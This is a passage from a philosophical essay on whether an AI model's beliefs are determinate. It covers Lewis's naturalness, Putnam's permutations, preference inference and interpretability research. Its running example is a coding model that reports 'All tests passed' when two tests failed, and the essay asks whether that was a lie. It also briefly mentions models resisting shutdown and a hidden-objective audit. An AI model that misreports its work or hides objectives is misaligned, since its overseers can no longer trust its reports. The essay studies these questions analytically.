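Lewis thought that many interpretations that seem tied are not, because one interpretation is better than another when the contents it assigns mark real similarities. Being green marks such a similarity, but being grue, Nelson Goodman's example, does not. A thing is grue if it is green and someone observes it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. Philosophers call properties like greenness natural, and Lewis called natural contents eligible. If eligibility counts in an interpretation's favour, step 5 of the argument for relativism fails wherever one interpretation has the more natural contents.

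### Putnam's permutations

Around 1980, Hilary Putnam argued that the way people use their words leaves almost entirely open what the words refer to. One version of his argument starts from a sensible interpretation and swaps the things the words refer to. Suppose the coding model writes "The login test failed." On the swapped interpretation, "the login test" refers to Mars, and "failed" applies to Mars in exactly the situations where the login test failed. The sentence is true in the same situations under both interpretations.

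The trick works for a whole language. Any one-to-one rearrangement of the things in the world replaces each thing x with a thing π(x). Every name that referred to x is reinterpreted to refer to π(x), and every predicate that applied to x is reinterpreted to apply to π(x). A name's new referent then falls under the reinterpreted predicate exactly when its old referent fell under the original. Williams, in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, calls the result a "permuted variant" and notes that it gives sentences the same truth conditions. Davidson's interpreter who took "Rome" to refer to an area 100 miles south of Rome was using a mild version of this method.

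A permuted variant would not make a false report true, but another of Putnam's arguments suggests that another interpretation could. Lewis (1984) reconstructs the argument in *Putnam's Paradox*. Suppose that the only constraint on what words refer to is that they make the speaker's whole theory true. If the world contains enough things, almost any consistent theory is true on some interpretation, so an ideal theory could never be false. By the same reasoning, an interpreter who cared only about truth could make "All tests passed" true along with everything else the model says, provided that what it says is consistent.

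The obvious remedy is to add a constraint, such as a causal link between words and things. Putnam replied that stating the constraint only adds more sentences to the theory, which are as easy to reinterpret as the rest. Lewis answered that an interpretation must conform to the constraint itself, not merely make our description of it true. Nobody has to establish the constraint by saying or thinking anything.

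Lewis favoured a constraint, taken from G. H. Merrill, on the things referred to. Most classes of things are miscellaneous, but a few have boundaries that follow objective sameness and difference, which makes them more eligible to be referred to. For Lewis, eligibility comes in degrees. The class of silver things is more eligible than the class of metal things, green things rank below both, and grue things rank lower still, though far above most classes. The best interpretation balances eligibility against making the theory true. The shuffled reading of "failed" applies the predicate to a planet because of what happened to a test, so it does badly on eligibility.

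Lewis accepted that some indeterminacy would remain. If a detective uses "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders, and two suspects fit the description equally well, the name refers equally to both.

### Thoughts without words

Reference is a side issue for an interpretationist who wants to know what a system believes. Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, raised the same problem directly for belief and desire. For Lewis, an interpretation consists of two functions, C for the subject's credence in each possible world and V for each world's desirability. The interpretation fits if, whatever evidence the subject receives, the subject's behaviour is at least as good, according to C and V, as any alternative.

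Two worlds are equivalent if the subject has the same evidence and behaves the same way in both. Lewis observed that fit depends only on the total credence in each group of equivalent worlds and on the expected desirability within the group. An interpreter can therefore swap worlds inside a group without losing fit. Suppose a coding agent never opens certain files, which are intact in one world and corrupt in an equivalent world. The rest of the agent's credence is spread over worlds outside this group.

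| | Files in order: credence, desirability | Files corrupt: credence, desirability | Total credence | Sum of credence × desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible interpretation | 0.4, 10 | 0.1, −10 | 0.5 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| Perverse interpretation | 0.1, −10 | 0.4, 10 | 0.5 | −1 + 4 = 3 |

On the perverse interpretation, the agent thinks the files are probably corrupt and hopes they are. Both interpretations make sense of everything the agent does. E and F at least agreed about all of an agent's preferences, but these two interpretations disagree about whether the agent wants the files to be in order.

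Lewis's remedy was to refine the principle of charity so that the interpreter attributes attitudes that would be reasonable for someone who had lived the subject's life. A reasonable person who has seen many green emeralds expects the next one to be green, not grue, and wants a long life, not a long life unless born on a Monday. Naturalness here helps determine which beliefs and desires are reasonable. It can also constrain what words refer to, but one can accept either role without the other.

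Naturalness is also only one part of charity. Schwarz (2006), in *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, points out that a saucer of mud is hardly less natural than a saucer of mushroom soup, though it would be perverse to interpret a diner as wanting the mud. Similarly, in the case of the corrupt files, corruption is an ordinary property. The reason to reject the perverse interpretation is that nothing in the agent's experience would make it reasonable to expect or welcome corruption.

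### A network that adds

Lewis applied the idea to a puzzle that Saul Kripke had drawn from Wittgenstein, which is easy to adapt to a neural network. Suppose developers train a network on sums of numbers below 1,000, and it always gives the right answer. The plus-like reading is that it adds, while the quus-like reading is that it "quadds", meaning it gives the sum if both numbers are below 1,000 and gives 5 otherwise. Testing it on 1,200 + 7 would normally show which reading is right, but suppose the network can't take in numbers above 999, so everything it does or could do fits both readings.

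Lewis thought that addition wins by default. To add is to go on in the same way when the numbers get big, while quadding is "worse by a disjunction", since its definition needs an "otherwise". He allowed that someone could decide to quad, for example to tease philosophers, but that decision would be a positive fact in favour of the odder reading. For a network, the equivalent might be a separate branch in its circuits that checked the size of the numbers and would return 5 for large ones.

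This is a good answer to the puzzle, but it doesn't help the developer who wants to know whether the coding model lied. L (lie) and M (mistake) attribute about equally natural beliefs to the model, so Lewis's preference can't decide between them, though it does rule out bizarre rivals to both.

Naturalness might help indirectly. C and D disagree about what "believes" applies to, and if one of their candidates is a more natural kind of state, perhaps that is what the word means. Schwarz (2014) notes in *Against magnetism* that philosophers including Brian Weatherson and Ted Sider have used "magnetism", the claim that natural properties attract our words, in this way. However, neither candidate looks like a category of fundamental physics, and it is hard to see why going by a model's answers should pick out a more natural state than going by what it relies on, or the reverse.

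### How much naturalness should count

Lewis said that the best interpretation balances naturalness against fit, but he didn't say how to weigh them. Suppose an adding network that takes larger numbers than the last one gets 97 of 100 sums right, and all three errors occur where a digit has to be carried across more than four places. One interpreter says that the network adds and made three mistakes. Another says that it correctly computes a slightly odd function, addition without long carries. The second interpretation is better if the odd function's extra clause counts against it as much as two errors would, and the first is better if the clause counts as much as five, so whether the network made any mistakes depends on how we weigh naturalness against fit.

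Naturalness has to outweigh some misfit, and interpreters may differ about how much. They could avoid having to decide how much by using naturalness only to break exact ties in fit, but then they would always have to choose the odd function, since it fits all 100 answers. A system would hardly ever count as making a mistake, because for any record of behaviour there is some strange function that fits it perfectly.

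Giving naturalness too much weight is also a problem. In an early post, *Reference Magnetism*, Schwarz asked what sense it makes to say that a speaker communicates that a book is red if nothing in usage, in the beliefs of speaker and hearer, or in how people criticise such remarks reflects it. He also asked what is wrong with leaving meaning indeterminate where the facts about use don't settle it. An interpretationist can accept some indeterminacy of this kind. It becomes intolerable only if it extends to whether people expect emeralds to be green or grue.

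Robert Williams objects in "Eligibility and Inscrutability" (2007) that the simplest interpretation may be plainly wrong. On the usual reading of Lewis, a property is more natural the more briefly it can be defined in terms of fundamental properties. A definition of "passed the login test" in terms of particles and fields would be immensely long. But as Schwarz observes, any consistent theory can be interpreted as being about numbers, and it is far from obvious that such an interpretation must use very unnatural referents. Ranking interpretations by naturalness might then favour one on which the coding model's reports are about arithmetic.

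Weatherson's *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* replies that Lewis's theory, correctly interpreted, escapes this objection. On his reading, "meaning equals use plus naturalness" was never the theory itself, only a handy rule that sometimes gives the wrong answer. Schwarz goes further and denies that Lewis ever held the magnetic view of words. On Lewis's considered account, sentences get their meanings from conventions, which rest on speakers' beliefs and expectations, and other principles exclude the arithmetical reading long before naturalness matters. For instance, a state typically caused by failure messages is a poor candidate for a belief about prime numbers.

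The historical question remains open. Frederique Janssen-Lauret and Fraser MacBride cite Lewis's letters against Schwarz, including one from 2001 in which Lewis writes that fairly determinate content "requires reference magnetism". Schwarz answers in *Lewis on magnetism* that naturalness can affect language indirectly, through its role in belief and desire. Either way, an interpretationist about belief needs naturalness to have that role in belief and desire.

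Schwarz doubts that naturalness has even that role. He would replace Lewis's general principle with particular ones, such as that people don't generally believe that soup turns into a kangaroo when nobody is looking. Such principles may be enough for interpreting people, but they describe what people are like, and an interpreter of a language model can't assume that they carry over. A general preference for natural contents would at least apply to any system, so it is harder to do without when interpreting an AI than when interpreting a person.

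Williams later offered an alternative in *The Metaphysics of Representation*, which Chalmers summarises as combining interpretationism about thought with teleosemantics about perception. Teleosemantics is the view that a state represents whatever it has the function of responding to, where evolution or learning supplies the function. This gives the interpreter some fixed contents. The interpreter then assigns the rest so as to make the subject as reasonable as possible, and a preference for green over grue follows from what being reasonable requires. The approach doesn't need a separate rule for weighing naturalness against other criteria, but it does need an account of reasonableness that the interpreter can apply to a system quite unlike a person.

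### Splitting behaviour into aims and planning

Computer scientists faced a version of Lewis's problem when they tried to infer people's preferences from their behavior. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked whether favoring simple explanations would solve it.

They describe an agent's behaviour by a policy, which specifies what it does in every state it could be in. A planner produces this policy from a reward function, which scores each action in each state between −1 and 1. The planner can turn any reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the agent's rationality, biases and errors. An observer who already knows the entire policy and the environment still has to split the policy into a planner and a reward function. More observation can't help, because the observer can already predict everything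 the agent will do.

Their first result is that any reward function is compatible with any policy. The proof takes one line, since there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that policy. This is unsurprising, because they have not yet assumed anything about planners. The natural next step is to prefer the simplest pair of planner and reward function, measuring complexity by the length of the shortest program that generates the pair.

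Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this fails. Running the planner on the reward in any compatible pair gives the policy, and a few more lines of code convert the policy into a degenerate pair. So the degenerate pairs are at most slightly longer than the shortest compatible pair.

| Planner | Reward | What the agent would want |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the policy whatever the reward | Zero for everything | Nothing |
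| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the agent in fact does, 0 for anything else | To do exactly what it does |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the agent in fact does, 0 for anything else | Never to do what it does |
| The intended planner, reversed | The intended reward, reversed | The opposite of what it seems to want |

The first three pairs are among the simplest. The fourth is about as simple as the intended pair, because reversing both parts takes very little code. Under the fourth pair, a person who seems to want healthy children wants sick ones and fails at every attempt to make them sick.

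The proof assumes a "reasonable" programming language, one that can express steps such as reversing a sign or picking the highest number in a short program. In a sufficiently contrived language, the intended pair could be the shortest. Counting running time as well as length still doesn't single out the intended pair. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that the intended pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. Their evidence is that human biases take a lot of detail to describe, and that nobody has yet found a simple way to separate people's aims from their errors.

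Lewis's principles do better here than simplicity alone, though not through naturalness alone. The second and third rewards have very unnatural contents, because "whatever the agent in fact does" groups together actions with nothing else in common. The first pair attributes no desires at all, and an interpretationist can reject it if attributing some makes the agent much easier to predict. Naturalness doesn't exclude the reversed pair, because sick children are no less natural a thing to want than healthy ones. Excluding it takes charity about rationality, since it describes an agent who always does the worst thing by its own standards.

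Armstrong and Mindermann reach a similar view from a different starting point. They say that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that nobody could learn these assumptions from observation alone. The assumptions also vary. One study they cite found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They conclude that a particular split of someone's behaviour would carry information about the culture, personality and even the past of whoever made it. This conclusion strongly supports the relativism objection.

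The theorem covers only behaviour, but an interpreter who follows Lewis can also look at the agent's internal workings. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice, who holds a strong hand at poker, calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he will win. These two rewards are exact opposites, but an observer could tell them apart by checking whether the program she runs estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. However, the observer must know that a variable labelled as an estimate from the cards really is one, and the variables in a trained network don't come with labels.

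Later work has mostly tried to supply the missing assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann thought one attempt was promising. It started with a planner that was rational apart from random noise, then adjusted the planner to fit a systematically irrational agent. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post by one of the two, contrasts preferences with physics. If two physical theories make the same predictions, it makes no practical difference which one we use. But a machine trying to help Alice would do opposite things depending on which preferences it attributed to her.

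### Whose naturalness counts for an AI

Lewis thought naturalness was objective and left it to physics to discover the most natural properties. This would avoid relativity, since physics is the same for every interpreter. But tests, programs and lies are so far from physics that nobody could work out which of two everyday contents has the shorter definition in physical terms. Schwarz also doubts that our ordinary understanding of one another makes physicists the final authority on what people believe.

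Some philosophers deny that there is any objective ranking. On their view, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, people mistake their own interests and purposes for differences in the world. *No Work For a Theory of Universals* tries to avoid relying on the ranking by rebuilding Lewis's accounts, including his account of reference, without perfectly natural properties.

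Naturalness could also be measured by how much evidence a learner needs to form a belief. Drobňák (2018), in *Epistemological Naturalness*, finds this measure in Weatherson and contrasts it with the usual one, length of definition. The evidence measure is much closer to what makes green a more useful concept than grue. But the amount of evidence needed depends on the learner. A concept that comes easily to a child may be hard for a language model, and vice versa.

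So perhaps an interpreter should use the similarities that the network relies on. Researchers look for these with a sparse auto-encoder, a second network that describes the first one's activity using a few active features from a very large set. Chalmers discusses a 2024 study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in which the largest set had 34 million features, with about 100 active at a time. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, Claude talked about the bridge obsessively. Just under half of the features seemed to make sense to the interpreter, but the interpreter was Claude rather than a person. Chalmers allows that some of the others may carry information that is useful to the network but hard for people to interpret.

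These features are a less neutral guide than they appear. Which features are found depends partly on the auto-encoder. Just over half of London's boroughs had features of their own, and Chalmers thinks a larger auto-encoder with more training might find more of the missing concepts. The features also need interpreting. A feature that has so far responded to every green thing has also responded to every grue thing. The network's activity to date can't show which of the two it represents, so an interpreter who says "green" is already using some other measure of naturalness.

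Some philosophers take seriously the idea that an AI system's contents might not match any of ours. Eklund, in *AI and Alien Languages*, distinguishes three possibilities that Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever raised. A system might have a simple predicate for a grouping that seems arbitrary to us, as "grue" does. It might have sentences built from something other than names and predicates. Or it might have no sentences with truth conditions, only something like constraints on probabilities. Eklund thinks it plausible that languages of the first kind are possible and perhaps actual, but he doesn't call them alien, because their structure is familiar. He believes that structurally alien languages are possible too, but admits that the known examples are open to doubt.

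Eklund says the most reasonable view may well be that AI systems trained on human text simply use human language with its ordinary meanings. He is more open to alien structure in a language that AI systems developed for themselves. Naturalness would be of little use for interpreting a language with such a structure, because Lewis's ranking applies to properties and can't help an interpreter choose between contents that don't attribute properties to anything. If the contents also had no truth conditions, whether the system believed that two tests had failed might be the wrong sort of question.

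Grue-like predicates are the more pressing case for the relativism objection. Suppose a coding model has a strong internal feature that is active whenever a log shows no failures, whether because all the tests passed or because the log was cut short. The model writes "All tests passed" whenever the feature is active. Two interpreters, G and H, look at a case where two tests failed but the log was cut short before either failure appeared.

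G and H both prefer the more natural content, as Lewis recommends, but they reach incompatible verdicts because they measure naturalness differently. G measures it by human concepts. "All tests passed" is the more natural content for a programmer, so G says that the model has a false belief and made a mistake. H measures it by the network's own features. For the network, "no failure shown" is a single category and "passed" is not, so H says that the model has a true belief but expresses it with a misleading word.

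More evidence would often help. If the model were shown the missing part of the log, it might withdraw its report as false, which would suggest that it had meant what a programmer would mean. Or it might stand by the report, saying that the log it saw contained no failures. But its reaction could be mixed, or G and H could explain it differently, G by a second mistake and H by a change in how the model uses the word. If they still disagreed once they knew everything about the model, the principle "prefer natural contents" would not determine whose similarities to use. The model's belief would then be relative to a choice of similarities, which is part of the standard of interpretation.

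## Whether ideally informed interpreters would converge

A realist about belief may suspect that G and H still disagree only because they haven't learned enough or thought hard enough. On this reply, interpreters who had all the relevant facts about a model and could reason without limit would reach the same interpretation. Step 4 of the argument for relativism would be false of them, and everyone else's verdicts would be better or worse estimates of theirs. Convergence would be good evidence that there is a fact to find, and the realist wouldn't have to follow Byrne's interpretivism in defining belief by what an ideal interpreter would say.

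### Triangulation

Davidson's support for this reply comes from an idea he called triangulation. In "Rational Animals" (1982), he observed that someone fixed to one spot can see an object's direction but not its distance, while sightings from two places give both. He thought that our idea of an objective world arises in a similar way but takes two creatures. Each responds to the same thing and to the other's responses. Once they can communicate, each can find that the other disagrees about what the thing is like, and so get the idea of being wrong about it.

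Suppose one engineer says the coding model believes two tests failed, and another denies it. On Davidson's view, they can understand each other only if they share a great many beliefs about a common world. If they do understand each other, they are talking about the same model and mean the same by "believes", so they must hold that one of them is wrong.

This doesn't show that they would ever agree, and it may not even show that one of them is wrong. Before Einstein, two astronomers who disagreed about whether two distant events were simultaneous would also have assumed that one of them was mistaken, though both could have been right. Triangulation also requires both observers to look at the same thing, but C looks at what the coding model relies on and D looks at its answers, which are different facts about the model. C and D could discover this by talking, but they still wouldn't know which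 of the two facts is the belief.

### What shared evidence guarantees

A more precise argument for convergence comes from probability theory. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about two people, A and B, who start with different probabilities, watch the same endless stream of evidence, and update by Bayes's rule. As QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* explains, if B's initial probabilities leave open everything that A's do, then A should be certain that the largest gap between their probabilities for any claim about the future evidence will shrink towards zero. If A's initial probabilities also leave open everything that B's do, both should be certain of this.

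For example, A and B disagreed about whether the coding model had lied. A began with a probability of 0.6 for L (lie) and B with 0.2, and the transcript was 1.25 times as likely under L as under M (mistake). Now suppose that L and M are about a standing habit of the model, and that A and B read many more transcripts, each of which favours L by the same factor. The table compares this case with one in which every transcript is equally likely under L and M.

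| Transcripts read | A, ratio 1.25 | B, ratio 1.25 | A, ratio 1 | B, ratio 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 30 | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

With a ratio of 1.25, the starting difference hardly matters after 30 transcripts. With a ratio of 1, A's odds stay at 3 to 2 and B's at 1 to 4, however many transcripts they read. This is consistent with the theorem, which is about predictions of evidence, because A and B make identical forecasts from the beginning and so have no gap to close. Two people can share all their predictions of evidence and still disagree about what the model believes. Armstrong and Mindermann's pairs of planner and reward are rival hypotheses of this kind, because every compatible pair predicts the same behaviour.

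An interpretationist should also find A's leftover 0.6 puzzling. If L and M agree about all possible evidence, and neither is the better interpretation, then nothing could make L true and M false, so the 0.6 does not estimate anything.

The theorem's condition is also more demanding than it sounds. Suppose one interpreter is certain that the model has a 10 per cent chance of misreporting each run, independently of the others, and a second is certain that the figure is 20 per cent. Both accept that any finite record could occur, but each gives zero probability to the other's long-run rate, so they will keep forecasting 10 and 20 per cent whatever they see. They would satisfy the condition if each gave even a 1 per cent probability to the other's figure. Certainty is therefore the main obstacle, and an interpreter who is certain that language models never lie may keep that belief whatever the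 evidence.

Interpreters of neural networks may also be unsure what they have observed. An engineer can measure a network's activity exactly and still be only fairly confident that it is a sign of doubt. Huttegger's *Merging of Opinions and Probability Kinematics* (2015) extends the theorem to a form of Jeffrey conditioning, a rule for updating on uncertain evidence. So uncertain evidence need not prevent merging, although the merging is still only of the same kind.

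### Small networks with many explanations

An ideal interpreter would see everything inside the model, and that evidence might break ties like the one in the table. Whether it would leave only one interpretation is partly an empirical question.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated this question in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. To explain how the network does this, one has to identify the simpler logical steps it takes, such as AND and OR, and the parts of the network that carry them out.

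The researchers looked for explanations in two ways. First, they listed every circuit, meaning a part of the network that still computes XOR perfectly when everything else is removed, and looked for ways to interpret each neuron in it as a logical step. They found 85 circuits with an average of about 536 interpretations each, or more than 45,000 in all. Second, they took two algorithms for XOR and searched for places where the network might be running them. A place counted only if changing a step in the algorithm always had the same effect as changing the matching activity in the network. Both algorithms passed this test, with 159 matches between them.

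The same facts about a neuron can support two readings. Suppose a neuron's activity is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one is 1, and 1 when both are 1. If the interpreter counts any activity above 0.25 as "on", the neuron computes OR. With a threshold of 0.75, it computes AND. The neuron's activity and everything it passes on to the rest of the network are the same under both readings.

Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 by the first method and from 8 to 3,700 by the second. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow the options to one.

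These numbers make the problem look worse for a theory of belief than it is. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, but an interpretationist doesn't need to care where a belief is located. The 85 circuits may also show only that the network has several ways of doing the same job, in which case a fully informed interpreter could say that it contains all of them. The finding that different algorithms fitted the same network perfectly is more serious, because each algorithm implies different intermediate steps in the network.

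It is unclear how far this extends to language models. Networks trained on several logical tasks at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four tasks, and a language model learns far more than four. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They suggest that stricter tests might help, such as requiring an explanation to account for all the network's states and to justify leaving any part out.

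### The same method run twice

Nobody can list every explanation of a large language model, but researchers can check whether one method finds the same features each time they use it. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training several sparse autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights. They then paired features from two runs and counted a pair as shared if they pointed in nearly the same direction.

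The runs shared 42 per cent of their features for Pythia 160M, a small language model, and only 30 per cent for the much larger Llama 3 8B. Some of the features that only one run found were easy to understand, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Two interpreters who each relied on a different run would therefore have different lists of what the model represents, despite using the same method on the same data. Paulo and Belrose conclude that such a list is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the model's activity, not a complete list of the features it truly uses.

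Later work makes this look less bad for the realist. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 auto-encoders on GPT-2, an early language model, again changing only the seed. About 52 per cent of the features in a run reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, while about 10 per cent reappeared in almost none. Removing stable features damaged the auto-encoder's reconstruction of GPT-2's activity much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features tended to respond to superficial things, such as word fragments and punctuation.

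In each run, the unstable features occupied roughly the same region of the space of possible activity. Some of the disagreement between runs may therefore be only a difference in how they describe that region, as when two surveyors draw their axes at different angles across the same field. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect in an artificial example, but they don't claim that it explains every unstable feature. With more training, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8 per cent.

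Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, instead varied the amount of data, comparing auto-encoders trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens (pieces of text). On one model, Gemma 2 2B, an auto-encoder trained on 5 million tokens preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the full version, but only 2 per cent of its features closely matched the full version's. With 50 million tokens, 29 per cent did. So two descriptions of a network can capture what it does almost equally well while dividing up its activity quite differently.

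They also proved that the features will converge as the data grow, but they assumed that all the best solutions contain the same features. A realist can't use this theorem to show that there is a single best description, because the proof already assumes that there is one.

### Separate networks with similar representations

The realist can find better evidence in comparisons of networks that different teams trained on different data. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that increasingly capable networks are converging on a shared representation of the world, even when some learn from pictures and others from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

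Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that part of the evidence was an artefact of network size, because large networks score higher on many measures of similarity by chance alone. They tested 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model on 1,024 captioned pictures, and corrected for this effect by comparing the scores with those they got after shuffling the captions among the pictures. The correction reduced the correlation between one common measure of overall similarity and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. But a measure of how much each item's ten nearest neighbours overlapped between the two models kept a correlation of about 0.85.

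You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, showed that the agreement goes beyond near neighbours. They linked all the items in each model's representation using the shortest possible set of links, and found that all 204 pairs of models shared more links than chance would explain. The representations mostly matched in which items were similar, but not in how similar they were. At a fairly strict setting, only about 6 per cent of the original agreement about distance survived.

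Evidence of convergence calls for caution. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), researchers do not agree on what the representations are converging to. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a standard method for comparing two models that is inherently biased towards features they share.

Still, if networks group things much as people do, interpreters like G and H will disagree less often about naturalness. That might not help in their own case, because "passed" and "no failure shown" go together in nearly every log, and a rough agreement about which things are similar could easily fail to distinguish the two. Interpreters also might not converge even if networks do, since C and D could study two models with exactly the same representations and still disagree about which of the shared states are beliefs.

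### Combining the criteria

Even if full information reduced the candidates to a short list, the interpreters would still have to rank them, and most interpretationists judge by more than one criterion. Hattiangadi (2014) argues in *The Impossibility of Radical Interpretation* that this defeats even an ideal interpreter. Hattiangadi imagines Mary, who is perfectly rational and knows everything about Lewis's Karl except what he thinks and what his words mean. She knows his evolutionary history, his brain, his surroundings and everything he is disposed to do.

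No single criterion will lead Mary to the right interpretation. Karl is neither perfectly rational nor omniscient, so some incorrect interpretation is more charitable than the correct one, and Hattiangadi thinks the other proposed criteria fail in the same way. Mary therefore has to combine several rankings into one. Hattiangadi took up this problem again in *Radical Interpretation and The Aggregation Problem* (2020), a reply to Lewis.

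The criteria in Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, show what the problem looks like for an AI model. Their four requirements for a belief-like internal state are, in more detail:

- Accuracy: the beliefs are mostly true on subjects where one would expect the model to be right.
- Coherence: the beliefs are roughly consistent, extend to combinations such as "A and B", and don't change when one rephrases a sentence.
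- Uniformity: the same method of reading the beliefs works on every subject, from cities to numbers.
- Use: the model relies on the state in producing its output, so that altering it should make the model perform worse.

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that neither accuracy nor coherence is enough on its own. The early probe that failed on negated sentences was over 80 per cent accurate on sentences without negation. A coherent set of answers might reflect what most Westerners believe rather than what the model believes. All four requirements are matters of degree, and they don't say how much each should count.

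Although they designed the criteria for internal states, an interpretationist could use them to compare whole interpretations. Suppose there are three candidates for the coding model. X takes its answers at face value, Y sets aside answers that conflict with the rest, and Z goes by what the model relies on in its work. All three do equally well on uniformity. On the other criteria, they rank as follows:

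| Criterion | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | X | Y | Z |
| Coherence | Y | Z | X |
| Use | Z | X | Y |

Suppose an interpreter compares three interpretations of a model, X, Y and Z, on accuracy, coherence and use. X is better than Y on accuracy and use, Y is better than Z on accuracy and coherence, and Z is better than X on coherence and use. If the interpreter prefers whichever of two interpretations is better on most criteria, X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, so there is no best interpretation. More information about the model wouldn't help, because the rankings already take everything into account.

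Another way of combining the rankings would avoid this cycle, but it would have a different drawback. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem about combining voters' preferences, and Hattiangadi applies it to criteria. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* lists his conditions. Applied to interpretation, they require the method to produce a ranking without cycles, however the criteria rank the interpretations. If every criterion puts X above Y, the method must too. No single criterion may determine the ranking regardless of the others. Whether X ranks above Y may depend only on how the criteria rank those two. Except in the simplest cases, no method meets all of these conditions.

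An interpretationist could give up one of Arrow's conditions. Dennett could let predictive success decide every case, which would make one criterion a dictator, though he would still have to deal with ties. Or an interpretationist could say that real systems never produce rankings that form a cycle. This is possible, but nobody has shown it, and a theory of belief should also apply to systems that don't exist yet. Hattiangadi considers several ways of avoiding Arrow's result and argues that none makes sense for radical interpretation.

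### Where the weights come from

The most natural solution is to use more than rankings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* connects Arrow's result with "ordinalist" assumptions, under which only the order of a person's preferences counts, not their strength. Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements come in degrees, so an interpreter could score each interpretation on each criterion and add up the weighted scores. Totals can tie, but they can't form a cycle. The scores below, out of 10, fit the rankings above.

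| | Accuracy | Coherence | Use | Total, equal weights | Total, accuracy doubled | Total, coherence doubled | Total, use doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 4 | 6 | 19 | **28** | 23 | 25 |
| Y | 7 | 9 | 4 | **20** | 27 | **29** | 24 |
| Z | 4 | 6 | 9 | 19 | 23 | 25 | **28** |

Every choice of weights ranks one interpretation first, but each interpretation comes first under some choice. Equal weights are no more neutral than the others, because there is no obvious common unit for accuracy, coherence and use. Scoring coherence out of 20 instead of 10, for example, would double its influence without any change in the model.

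Something has to determine how the criteria are weighted, and one possibility is the interpreter's purpose. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that purposes play a role in their own criteria. They prefer accuracy to reasonableness because truth is easier to test, although Lewis's version of charity is closer to reasonableness. They call uniformity a pragmatic requirement and say that what satisfies it depends on the methods available to us. This is sensible for researchers who want a useful measure. But if purposes also determine the weights, interpreters with different purposes may correctly choose different interpretations, as the relativist claims.

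A second possibility is to choose whichever weights best predict what the model does. This would make the weights an empirical matter and the same for everyone. It would also make predictive success the only standard, with accuracy, coherence and use as rough guides to it. It would not decide between C and D, since they already make the same predictions.

The interpreters could also look for weights that give the right results in clear cases, where everyone agrees what somebody believes. In most clear cases, though, what people say, what they rely on and what is true all support attributing the same belief, so almost any weights give the right result. The weights matter in cases like the coding model, where the criteria conflict and there is no agreed answer to check the weights against.

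### The disagreements that remain

Full information would settle the dispute between A and B, and probably most of the recorded disputes about why models resist shutdown or attack strangers. The hidden-objective audit offers some support for this, since three of its four teams independently found the same objective. Full information would also show that some apparent conflicts between methods are differences of scale. But it wouldn't give C and D a common standard, or settle how interpreters who use several criteria should weigh them.

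The realist promised the interpreters unlimited reasoning as well as unlimited information, so perhaps C and D could reason their way to one standard. The merging theorem doesn't support this hope, because it is about learning from observations, and interpreters don't observe standards. But Hattiangadi's argument doesn't entirely rule out agreement, since ideal reasoners might discover a reason for one set of weights that nobody has thought of yet.

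C and D might also compare their standards, find no reason to prefer either, and both conclude that it is indeterminate whether the model believes that two tests failed. Ideally informed interpreters would then agree, and relativism would be false of this case. The realist would have won the argument, but the developer, who asked whether the model lied, would still not know.

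## Replies that idealize the interpreter or remove it

One reply is that the coding model believes whatever an ideal interpreter would say it believes. When C and D contradict each other, at least one of them also contradicts the ideal interpreter and is therefore wrong. Competent interpreters would still reach incompatible interpretations, but one interpretation would be privileged, so the argument for relativism would fail at step 5. A realist could also drop the interpreter and hold that the facts about the model determine which interpretation is correct.

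### Byrne's biconditional

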